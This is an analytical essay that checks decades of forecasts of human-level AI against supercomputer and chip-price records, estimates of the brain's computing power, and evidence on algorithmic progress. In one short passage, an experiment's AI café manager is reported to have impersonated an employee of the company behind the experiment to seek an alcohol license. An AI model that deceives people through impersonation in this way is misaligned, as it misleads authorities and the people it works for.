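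The review does include impressive results. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI system can work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that other specialists rejected the claim that AGI is here. Part of the trouble is the term itself, whose technical meaning has shifted, as Musser (2026) describes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

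The evidence is mixed on whether AI can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Wiblin (2026) reviewed it in July in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* The best models often completed programming tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours. On a set of well-defined tasks from 44 occupations, AI graders preferred the human expert's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. Human graders might have been less generous to the AI, but a year earlier the AI graders had preferred the human experts' answers.

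AI did much worse at open-ended work. An AI manager had run a real café in Stockholm for two months. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it sometimes forgot to order food. It also impersonated an employee of the company behind the experiment to try to get an alcohol license. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. On a test that simulates a month of office work in fields such as product management, the leading model met every requirement in only about 3% of tasks.

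Stronger models have come out since July, so these results probably understate what AI can do now. AI in December 2026 does a large share of well-defined intellectual work at least as well as human experts, but it has not been shown to do nearly all of it. The scorecard below therefore treats human-level AI as not yet here. If Huang's claim is right, the forecast AI dates that have not yet arrived are too late, but the dates that have already passed would still be misses.

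### The scorecard

Moravec was right in 1978 to expect 10^12 ops for $10 million by the start of the century. Bostrom noted in 1998 that IBM was to deliver a machine of 10^13 ops in 2000 for $85 million, and at that price $10 million bought about 1.2 × 10^12 ops. In 2004, Moravec described a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that cost about $6 million and ran at over 10^13 ops. The cluster fulfilled his 1988 forecast for a $10 million machine at least five years early. Its price also suggests that $1 million first bought 10^12 ops in about 2003, roughly 15 years after the date he gave in 1976.

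| Forecaster and year | Hardware dates | AI date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Untested, as nobody made the Apollo-scale effort | None |
| Moravec, 1976 | Wrong by about 15 years | 1980s: missed by 37 years so far |
| Moravec, 1978 | Right for $10 million; up to nine years too early for the first machine | 2010: missed by 16 years so far |
| Moravec, 1988 | Right for $10 million and for $1,000, both early | 2028 and 2038: not yet due |
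| Moravec, 1998–1999 | Right for supercomputers and for $1,000 | 2040: not yet due |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Right for 10^14 and 10^17 | Superintelligence by 2033: not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 1999–2001 | Supercomputer more than a year late; $1,000 machine over 200 times too slow at the end of 2025 | 2029: not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Supercomputer about a year late; $1,000 machine over 100 times too slow at the end of 2025 | 2029: not yet due |
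| Yudkowsky, 1999 | None | 2020: missed by six years so far |
| Legg, 2011 | None | Most likely year, 2025, has passed; average, 2028, not yet due |

The shortfalls for Kurzweil's $1,000 machines are measured at 16-bit precision. Legg's forecast was a probability distribution, so one year passing without human-level AI is only slight evidence against it.

The AI forecasts for dates up to 2020 failed, and those for 2028 to 2040 are still open. Fewer of these forecasts have failed than their reputation suggests, and Moravec's 2010 date wasn't based on a brain estimate. The hardware record is stronger evidence against the brain-equivalent argument. Supercomputers passed every estimate from 10^14 to 10^17 between 2005 and 2018, but human-level AI did not arrive at any of those points. It is too early to judge forecasts that AI would follow the first fast enough machine by 20 or 30 years.

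A forecast about hardware alone is wrong if no machine reaches the stated speed at the stated price by the stated date. The absence of human-level AI does not make it wrong. By this standard, Bostrom's supercomputer dates were right and Kurzweil's date for a $1,000 machine was wrong, whatever happens to AI by 2029.

Calling the speed "brain-equivalent" adds a claim that is harder to test. If the claim is that human-level AI needs at least that much computing, then human-level AI running on a much slower machine would refute it. Bostrom doubted that human-level AI could run on much less than 10^14 ops. If the claim is that the speed is enough, a fast machine without human-level AI doesn't refute it, because the right software may not exist yet. Testing that claim takes a working program or a better measurement of the brain.

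## Were the estimates of the brain wrong?

The early brain estimates were rough, and some were probably wrong by a factor of 100 or more. But the largest errors were probably overestimates, which can't explain why human-level AI didn't arrive when the hardware did. Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17 operations per second and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 are both based on nerve cells signaling far more often than the brain's energy supply seems to allow. Moravec's 10^14 may be too low, perhaps by a factor of ten. If so, supercomputers reached the right figure in 2008 instead of 2005.

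### Scaling up from the retina

For his later estimates, Moravec wanted a part of the brain whose work engineers already knew how to program. He chose the retina, which is easy to study and sends its results to the rest of the brain through a nerve of about a million fibers. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, treated the signal in each fiber as the result of one small calculation, which detects an edge or some movement in one patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images per second, and robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. The retina's work therefore comes to

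10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina by Moravec's reckoning. Multiplying 10^9 by 10^5 gives 10^14.

The last multiplication is the weakest step. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. The brain is only 30,000 times as large as a full square centimeter of that thickness, so the factor of 100,000 implies a retina about a third that size.

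Volume may also be the wrong thing to scale by. When Moravec scaled by neuron count in 1988, he got only 10^13, because the brain's neurons are larger than the retina's and fewer fit in the same volume. That estimate implies that the brain has 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. But the counts he published in 1998, 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, give a ratio of only 1,000 and an estimate of 10^12.

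Whether to scale by volume or by number of neurons depends on whether a large neuron does more computing than a small one. By Moravec's figures, the average neuron in the retina is equivalent to ten instructions per second. Scaling by volume gives 1,000 for the average neuron in the brain, and his only reason for the difference was size. In his 2000 article *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called this step a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

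Joseph Carlsmith (2020) later reviewed the subject for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. He considered scaling from the retina to the whole brain by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and got factors from 1,000 to 1 million. Multiplying Moravec's 10^9 for the retina by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain.

The 10^9 is doubtful too, because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to different levels of light. Some neural networks predict the retina's output better than simpler models, and Carlsmith estimates that running one for a whole retina would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. He puts little weight on this result. The networks may use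 far more arithmetic than the task requires, and he is unsure how much more computation they would need to go from the small patches they model to a million fibers.

Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue's speed at chess was about 1/30 of his figure for the brain, and it played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess at 1/30 efficiency, but he had not measured that efficiency separately. If he had guessed 1/3,000, the same match would have supported an estimate of 10^16 for the brain.

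Another check estimated the brain's speed from its memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, so a computer with that much memory would run at about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 ops. But that ratio comes from what computer buyers find convenient. Moravec pointed out that audio processors have much more speed relative to their memory, and time-lapse security cameras have much less.

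Estimates based on other parts of the nervous system provided better support. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that an estimate based on the early stages of hearing also gave 10^14. Kurzweil obtained 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. The simulation needed 10^8 calculations per second for 10^4 neurons, or 10^4 for each neuron. These estimates start from different tissue, so their rough agreement is some evidence for them, although each extrapolates from a small region to the whole brain.

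Even if 10^14 is enough for human-level AI, the first such system may need more. Moravec's figure allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, and a neuron can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that second. He acknowledged that this was probably too little to simulate an actual neuron. His figure assumed very efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of about a thousand neurons. Bostrom pointed out that if researchers can't write such programs until they have built a whole working brain, the savings will come only after human-level AI exists. The first system would then need something closer to Bostrom's upper figure.

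### Counting synapses

Bostrom's upper figure and Kurzweil's estimate are both synapse counts multiplied by a signal rate. Bostrom also multiplied by five because he assumed that each signal carries about five bits. His numbers give 2.5 × 10^17, which he wrote as 10^17. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil (1992) had already made the count behind his later forecasts.

| | Bostrom | Kurzweil |
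|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| Connections per neuron | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Signals or calculations per second at each connection | 100 | 200 |
| Operations per signal | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Total at 0.1 to 1 signals per second | 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15 | 10^13 to 10^14 |

The rate of signals is the least reliable number in both columns. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals usually show rates below ten, and even those may be too high because recordings tend to pick up the most active cells. The brain's energy supply limits the average rate further. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites a 2003 study by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who estimated that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire 0.16 times a second on average. An average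 of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, the range used in the last row of the table. At those rates, Kurzweil's method gives at most Moravec's figure, and Bostrom's gives up to 25 times that figure. The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10 signals per second. At 10, the totals would be ten times the upper figures in the last row, but still below Kurzweil's and Bostrom's original estimates.

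Bostrom's factor of five is also questionable, since he counts five bits as five operations. In the simplest model of a synapse, a signal adds to the receiving neuron's voltage. A computer can do that with one addition, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. Without the factor of five, Bostrom's count at the lower signal rates is 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^14.

Bostrom had already described his total as an upper bound. He wrote that the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to stand out from the noise. He considered raising the total tenfold, because a simulation might have to update each connection every millisecond instead of every ten milliseconds if the exact timing of signals matters. He decided against this because his other inputs already seemed too high.

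The same issue separates many low estimates from high ones. A program that computes only when a signal arrives at a synapse processes 10^13 to 10^15 events per second, while one that updates every synapse every millisecond performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, even if most synapses are idle.

Kurzweil's 1992 article also shows how little the brain estimate mattered to some of the forecasts. He compared his brain estimate of 2 × 10^16 with a specialized neural computer that could process 128 million connections per second, which was about 150 million times too slow. He expected personal neural computers to close the gap in about 20 years, by 2012, because he assumed that both the number of computing elements and the speed of each would double every 18 months. If only their combined power doubled every 18 months, closing the gap would take 41 years, until 2033. Choosing the faster growth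 rate moved the date by about as much as a 10,000-fold change in the brain estimate would have at the slower rate.

### How much detail matters

Ten years after his first paper, Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg published *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They estimated how much computing it would take to run a software copy of a scanned human brain at different levels of detail. For each level, they multiplied the number of things to simulate by the number of arithmetic operations each one needs per step and the number of steps per second. They also estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing, using a faster trend for supercomputers and a slower one for ordinary computers.

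| What the simulation represents | FLOP/s needed | Available for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 or 2023 |
| Individual neurons and their signals | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 or 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations within each neuron | 10^25 | 2044 or 2087 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 or 2201 |

Sandberg and Bostrom called these order-of-magnitude estimates "quite debatable". Carlsmith noticed that the second row doesn't follow from their method. A simulation with 10^15 connections, ten FLOP per connection at each step, and 1,000 steps per second needs 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the printed figure. The faster price trend was also too optimistic. At the end of 2025, $1 million of AI chips bought about 9 × 10^16 operations per second at 16-bit precision, less than a tenth of what Sandberg and Bostrom thought it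 might buy by 2019.

The table contains the strongest argument for blaming the brain estimates. If human-level AI requires simulating the electrical activity inside each neuron, Moravec's figure was too low by a factor of 100 million, and no computer in 2026 is close to powerful enough. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, participants expected a faithful copy to need a level of detail between the table's second and fourth rows.

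But copying a brain is a different goal from matching its abilities. A copy must preserve whatever makes one person's brain behave as it does, while an AI system only has to do the same tasks. Even a simulation can often leave out most of the biology. The roadmap cites neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's comparison of formulas for how a neuron fires. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which model the flow of charged atoms through a cell's membrane, take 1,200 FLOP per millisecond and reproduce 19 features of real neurons. A simpler formula by Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond and reproduces 21. Simulating 10^11 neurons would take 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations and 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s with Izhikevich's formula, not counting synapses.

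Kurzweil's two estimates in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* differ in a similar way. The higher estimate, 10^19, allows 1,000 calculations for every signal at a connection, while the lower one, 10^16, covers only what each brain region does.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task the human brain can. He compared this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many must be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. His figures are likewise estimates of how much computing would be enough, and the minimum could be lower.

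The method Carlsmith trusted most starts from the signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each handling 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. The simplest model needs one FLOP per signal, but Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case synapses do something more complicated. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He separately estimated that computing when each neuron fires takes 100 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range for the whole brain.

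Carlsmith then considered what this budget leaves out. Learning changes the strength of synapses, but many of the changes happen slowly, and his best guess was that they would fit within the same budget, though he considered this one of the largest uncertainties in the method. The brain also uses chemical messengers that spread through the space between cells, and its non-neuronal cells may process information too. These signals are mostly slower or less precisely targeted than those at synapses. By one estimate, a cell releases a packet of the hormone oxytocin only once every few seconds. Carlsmith thought such processes might be important to how the brain works without adding much to the computing it needs.

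His other methods are to scale up from a brain region that computers can already imitate, to calculate a physical limit from the brain's energy use, and to compare communication within the brain with communication within computers.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, using Moravec's 10^9 | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, using neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
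| Visual cortex, using image-recognition networks | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit | Up to about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | From 10^14 or less up to 3 × 10^17 |

The visual cortex estimate begins with a network that takes 10^9 FLOP to classify an image. People can recognize about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith guessed that the network would need 100 times as much computing to equal human vision, and that between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain does comparable work. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He described these inputs as "very made-up".

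The energy limit comes from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The brain may work in ways that erase fewer bits, so the computing power needed to match its abilities could exceed this figure. Several experts nevertheless told Carlsmith that the true requirement must be far lower.

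AI Impacts measured the brain's communication by estimating how often signals cross synapses, then compared that rate with how quickly supercomputers move through a network of linked points in a standard test. If the brain had the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as eight supercomputers, it would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead compared the brain with a single V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and judged that the chip communicates at least as well, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

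Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. He put the chance that they require more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. Compared with 10^15, Moravec's estimate is one-tenth as large, Kurzweil's is 20 times as large, and Bostrom's upper figure is 100 times as large.

These conclusions depend on very limited knowledge of the brain. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the worm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied their field's standard methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter every part. The methods found patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

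Because so little is known, the estimates depend heavily on which side has to prove its case. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary. Others assume that a simulation needs the full complexity of the cell until someone shows that part of it can be left out. The second group can point to a 2020 study in which a deep neural network learned to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron. If every neuron needed a network like that, simulating the brain would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith sides more with the first group, but he warns that the experts he spoke to may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

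Agreement among published estimates is also limited evidence that they are right, because many share a method. Carlsmith found at least nine that multiply synapses by a signal rate, with results from about 10^12 to 10^17. They differ mainly in the numbers they use, so if the method is wrong, all of them are. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives a much wider range across the literature, from 10^12 to 10^28. The highest figure comes from treating tiny protein tubes inside cells as computing elements that switch every nanosecond, and AI Impacts doubts that every published estimate is credible.

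### What current AI models need

AI systems offer evidence that doesn't depend on neuroscience. If a language model uses two FLOP per active parameter for each token, one with 10^11 active parameters that produces 100 tokens per second needs 2 × 10^11 × 100 = 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That is a fifth of Moravec's estimate, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's 10^15 and 1/5,000 of Bostrom's upper figure. People speak two or three words a second, or roughly four tokens, and at that pace the model needs less than 10^12 FLOP/s.

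This model's size is only an example, since leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their models. But a model ten times as large would still need only 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s to produce 100 tokens per second.

Models in this range now do a large share of well-defined intellectual work at least as well as human experts. Doing this work at an expert level therefore does not seem to require 10^17 operations per second, and much of it may not require 10^14. In 2005, Blue Gene/L was nearly seven times faster than the example requires, so it had enough raw speed to run the finished model if its operators had been given it. Underestimating the brain's computing power therefore can't explain why such AI didn't exist in 2005.

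In 2019, the researcher Eric Drexler made a broader comparison using AI systems that recognize images, transcribe speech and translate text. He estimated how much of the brain does work similar to each system's and scaled up from there. He concluded that a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

None of this measures the brain itself. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic with a tiny fraction of 10^14 operations per second, but that only shows that people are inefficient at arithmetic. Language models may likewise be good at tasks that brains do inefficiently. A brain also controls a body and keeps learning as it works, and a model that did the same might need much more computing. The speed of one copy of a model is also not always the right number to use, because a hundred copies working together on a hard problem use 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

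A working system would show that a given computing speed is enough for human-level AI only if it could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The models of 2026 still do poorly at long, open-ended jobs. Running them with more computing power might fix that, so human-level AI could still need more than Moravec estimated, even though these models run on little.

### What an error costs in years

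At a public discussion in 2000, the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that the date would slip by nine years if his estimate was a thousand times too low, by 17 years if it was a million times too low, and by 26 years if it was a billion times too low (*Information Technology Symposium*, 2000).

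These figures are correct only if computing power doubles every 10 or 11 months. If it doubles every 18 months, the same errors shift the forecast by 15, 30 and 45 years. The price-performance of AI chips has recently doubled every 1.7 years, and at that pace the shifts are 17, 34 and 51 years. Kurzweil was right that exponential growth makes a forecast surprisingly tolerant of a bad brain estimate, but he overstated the tolerance by about half.

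An error in the brain estimate would have to be very large to explain the misses. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil's date for the Turing test, and an error in Moravec's estimate is the only reason it didn't arrive in 2005. Computing power that doubles every 18 months doubles 16 times in those 24 years, so his estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 2^16, or about 65,000. The brain would then need about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second, which is 65 times the top of Carlsmith's range for signals between neurons and more than 6,000 times the 10^15 he thought was probably enough.

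The supercomputer record gives a similar answer without an assumed doubling time.

| If the brain needs (ops) | Moravec's estimate was too low by | First computer that fast | Delay after June 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10 | June 2008 | 3 years |
| 10^16 | 100 | November 2011 | 6 years |
| 10^17 | 1,000 | June 2018 | 13 years |
| 10^18 | 10,000 | June 2022 | 17 years |
| 10^19 | 100,000 | None by November 2026 | More than 21 years |

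The hardware would still be too slow at the end of 2026 only if the brain needed more than 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second, the speed of the fastest computer on the TOP500 list. Carlsmith's probabilities imply that the chance of this is below 50%.

The brain estimate explains more of the error in Moravec's forecasts from the 1970s, when he put the brain at 10^12. Computers would need ten more doublings to reach 10^15, which would take 15 to 20 years at the doubling times he later reported for the 1970s and 1980s. His suggestion that AI might arrive in the 1980s has missed by 37 years so far, so the low estimate could account for about half of the miss.

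An error in the brain estimates would also matter for forecasts whose dates haven't passed, because they depend on cheap machines and computer prices now fall more slowly. If matching the brain takes 10^15 operations per second, a $1,000 computer will reach that level in about 2032 at 16-bit precision, instead of 2026. If it takes 10^17, the date is about 2043, three years after Moravec's date for human-level AI.

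The wait that began in 2005 had lasted 21 years by the end of 2026. A wrong brain estimate most plausibly explains about three of those years, or 13 if the requirement is at the top of Carlsmith's range, so at least eight years probably have another cause.

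## Was software the bottleneck?

Missing software can explain more of the wait after 2005 than a wrong brain estimate can. Blue Gene/L was fast enough to run a language model like those of 2026, but nobody had such a model or knew how to train one. Without the methods that came into use between 2012 and 2023, a researcher would have needed 20 to 3,360 times as much computing power to get the same results, depending on the size of the project. Hardware takes roughly 7 to 18 years to improve that much. But researchers needed fast computers to find many of those methods or show that they worked, so missing software doesn't explain the whole delay.

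### What the forecasters expected

Bostrom gave software its own section in his 1998 paper. He saw little promise in systems like CYC, a database of facts and rules of thumb entered by hand for over a decade. He expected researchers to build a network of artificial neurons and let it learn as a child does. The network would need fast hardware, sensory input, the right learning rules and a suitable initial structure. Cameras and microphones could already supply the input. He thought the brain might use only two or three learning rules, and that scientists were close to knowing them.

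Bostrom worried more about the initial structure. If every mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn wiring, engineers would have to work all of it out. He thought this unlikely because the cortex is so adaptable. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that tissue became sensitive to visual features. He concluded that engineers might need to learn rather little from neuroscience. He called his figure of fifteen years, which gave the date 2012, "a wild guess", and supported it by pointing to the field's progress over the previous fifteen.

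Moravec relied on what had happened when researchers got faster machines. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were carefully written by hand. Good programs for reading printed text appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and versions that could learn unusual typefaces from examples followed after 100 MIPS. Speech recognition followed a similar path. Faster computers let programs learn what programmers had no time to write, so better software seemed to come with the hardware.

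Moravec recalled in 2004 that John McCarthy, who named the field of AI and was his adviser at Stanford, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theory. McCarthy joked that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec instead wanted to build the big computer first and use it as "a platform to evolve the algorithms".

McCarthy was right that important ideas were missing, but no known method comes close to working at the speeds he had in mind. A language model with 100 billion active parameters that produces 100 tokens per second needs a computer about 20 million times as fast as a 1-MIPS machine.

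In *The Singularity*, a talk from about 2001, Kurzweil acknowledged that the software was "more controversial" than the hardware. He expected to get it by reverse-engineering the brain. He said researchers already had detailed mathematical models of several dozen brain regions, and he called it "a conservative scenario" that they would have a complete map of the brain and a model of every region within 30 years. If that took the full 30 years, the software would arrive in about 2031, two years after he expected a computer to pass the Turing test.

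Critics attacked this part of the argument at the time. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected in 2000 that software was not improving nearly as fast as chips. In 2010 John Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought nobody had more than the faintest idea how to reverse-engineer a brain. According to Rennie, Kurzweil trusted Moore's law to remove the obstacles. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued in 2011 that the brain gets harder to understand as research goes deeper, because each discovery reveals more complexity.

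These critics were right about neuroscience. But the AI systems of 2026 did not come from reverse-engineering the brain, so slow progress in neuroscience can't by itself explain the delay.

### The method that "doesn't scale well"

Developers train today's AI with backpropagation, which was already common in 1998. The program compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backward through the network to calculate how to adjust each connection. Bostrom wrote that this worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rises dramatically as the network grows. He also noted that the method needs a right answer for every output neuron, and doubted that the real world would supply such detailed feedback outside specialized tasks.

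Both problems were real, but neither stopped progress. In 2012 AlexNet, a network with 650,000 neurons, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin after its developers trained it with backpropagation on two graphics chips. Language models learn to predict the next word in ordinary text, so the text itself supplies the right answers.

The computing needed for training rises steeply with model size. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of text, and developers usually increase the amount of text roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore needs about 100 times as much computing. Faster chips and larger budgets made this growth possible.

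Bostrom's guess of 2012 looks more accurate than his reasoning. A network that learned from examples was a breakthrough that year, but it used the method he had doubted and relied little on new discoveries about the brain. In this case the basic software had existed since the 1980s but lacked enough computing power and data.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess offers a cleaner way to separate the effects of software and hardware, because ratings measure playing strength precisely and a new program can be run at the speed of an old computer. Michael Hippke did this in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). A hardware overhang exists when computers are fast enough for a task but the software isn't good enough to use them. Hippke took Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016 that doesn't use a neural network, and imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions it could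 examine. Stockfish 8 played at Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a desktop computer from 1994.

A year later he checked this in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using measured speeds for Stockfish on old processors. This moved the date to 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The chess programs people ran on home computers didn't reach that level until about 2006, so software held them back by ten years at most.

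Good software could not make up for a very slow machine. Halving the number of positions it searched lowered Stockfish's rating by only 14 points at the top of Hippke's range, but by 335 points at the bottom.

The result also undermines Moravec's use of Deep Blue to check his brain estimate. Home computers in 1997 ran at a little over 100 MIPS by his count, so Stockfish could have matched Kasparov with roughly 1/30,000 of Deep Blue's computing power. Applying Moravec's factor of 30 to Stockfish instead of Deep Blue gives only about 3,000 MIPS for the whole brain. Both estimates are for the same brain and differ only because the chess programs do.

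Hippke then tried the reverse, running an old program with more computing power. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Stockfish 3 from 2013 needed 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. A good home processor had become only eight times faster in the eight years between the two versions. That extra speed closed 30% to 50% of the gap in ratings, which leaves 50% to 70% for better software. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

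Over a longer period, hardware has helped more than software in reaching the chess standard of 1995. Hippke's measurements imply that Stockfish 8 could have won that year's computer chess championship with about 1/50 of the computing that the winner, Fritz, used. The price of computing has fallen by far more than a factor of 1,000 since then. Software mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, because no practical amount of extra speed would have lifted a 1995 program that far.

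Other fields also owe much of their progress to hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes 49% to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power, and so at most about half to better software and everything else.

### A neural network from 1989

Chess programs search through possible moves, which is very different from how a language model works. A 2022 test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is closer to modern AI. He rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. The original training took three days on a workstation, but Karpathy's laptop needed about 90 seconds.

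His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. The original images no longer existed, so he used similar ones from a later collection. Using methods from the intervening 33 years, he then changed how the program measured errors and adjusted parameters, trained it on slightly shifted copies of the images, and switched off random parts of the network during training to stop it from memorizing examples. Mistakes fell to 32. The improved training would have taken almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation. When he also trained the program on about seven times as many images, mistakes fell to 24.

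After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. Many later inventions help only in much larger networks, and he thought he would have needed a bigger computer to go much further in 1989. Reading digits is an easy task with little room for improvement, so the 60% drop in errors doesn't show how much modern methods would have helped with harder problems. But the test shows that the basic approach had hardly changed since 1989, so researchers had a small version of modern AI 16 years before a supercomputer reached Moravec's estimate of the brain.

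### Copying the brain

Lack of knowledge, rather than computing speed, held back attempts to copy brains. The Blue Brain project first aimed to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons within two or three years. According to Bostrom, running it in real time would take 2.28 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of Blue Gene/L's speed in October 2005. In 2015 the project published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from the cortex of a young rat. With the same computing power per neuron, running that in real time would take about 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which Blue Gene/L could also have supplied.

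The team lacked measurements. Nobody had mapped the tissue's roughly 37 million synapses individually, so the researchers filled in most of them using general rules about which kinds of cells connect. The simulation reproduced some patterns of activity seen in real tissue, but it performed no intellectual tasks. The project ended in 2024 without simulating a human brain, so it never gave Bostrom the evidence he had hoped for.

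The worm *C. elegans* is an even clearer case. Simulating its 302 neurons with the detailed Hodgkin-Huxley equations takes about 3.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s, not counting synapses. In June 2005, the supercomputer Blue Gene/L was about 380,000 times faster than that. Yet in 2020 there was still no faithful simulation of the worm. Its wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory, and a faster computer can't supply that information.

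These failures are strong evidence against Kurzweil's plan for getting the software, but weaker evidence about AI in general, because a network that learns from text doesn't need a map of the brain.

### How fast the methods improve

Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho led a 2024 study of 231 language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It found that the training compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, much faster than Cotra had assumed in her 2020 forecast. It also found that better methods contributed about half as much to progress as the growth in computing did.

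The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, but other estimates fall well outside it. Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest central estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. That estimate comes from tracking the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute.

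High estimates of this kind are fragile. Few models are available at each level, so one unusual model can produce an absurd rate. Ho found a case that implied a 30,000-fold gain in a year. A small model can also be trained on the output of a larger one, which makes it look more efficient than it is because the usual accounting leaves out the computing that went into the larger model.

Prices provide a partly independent check on the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, and they give a similar figure. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that openly available models become 3.22 times as efficient to run each year, with a likely range of 1.54 to 6.75.

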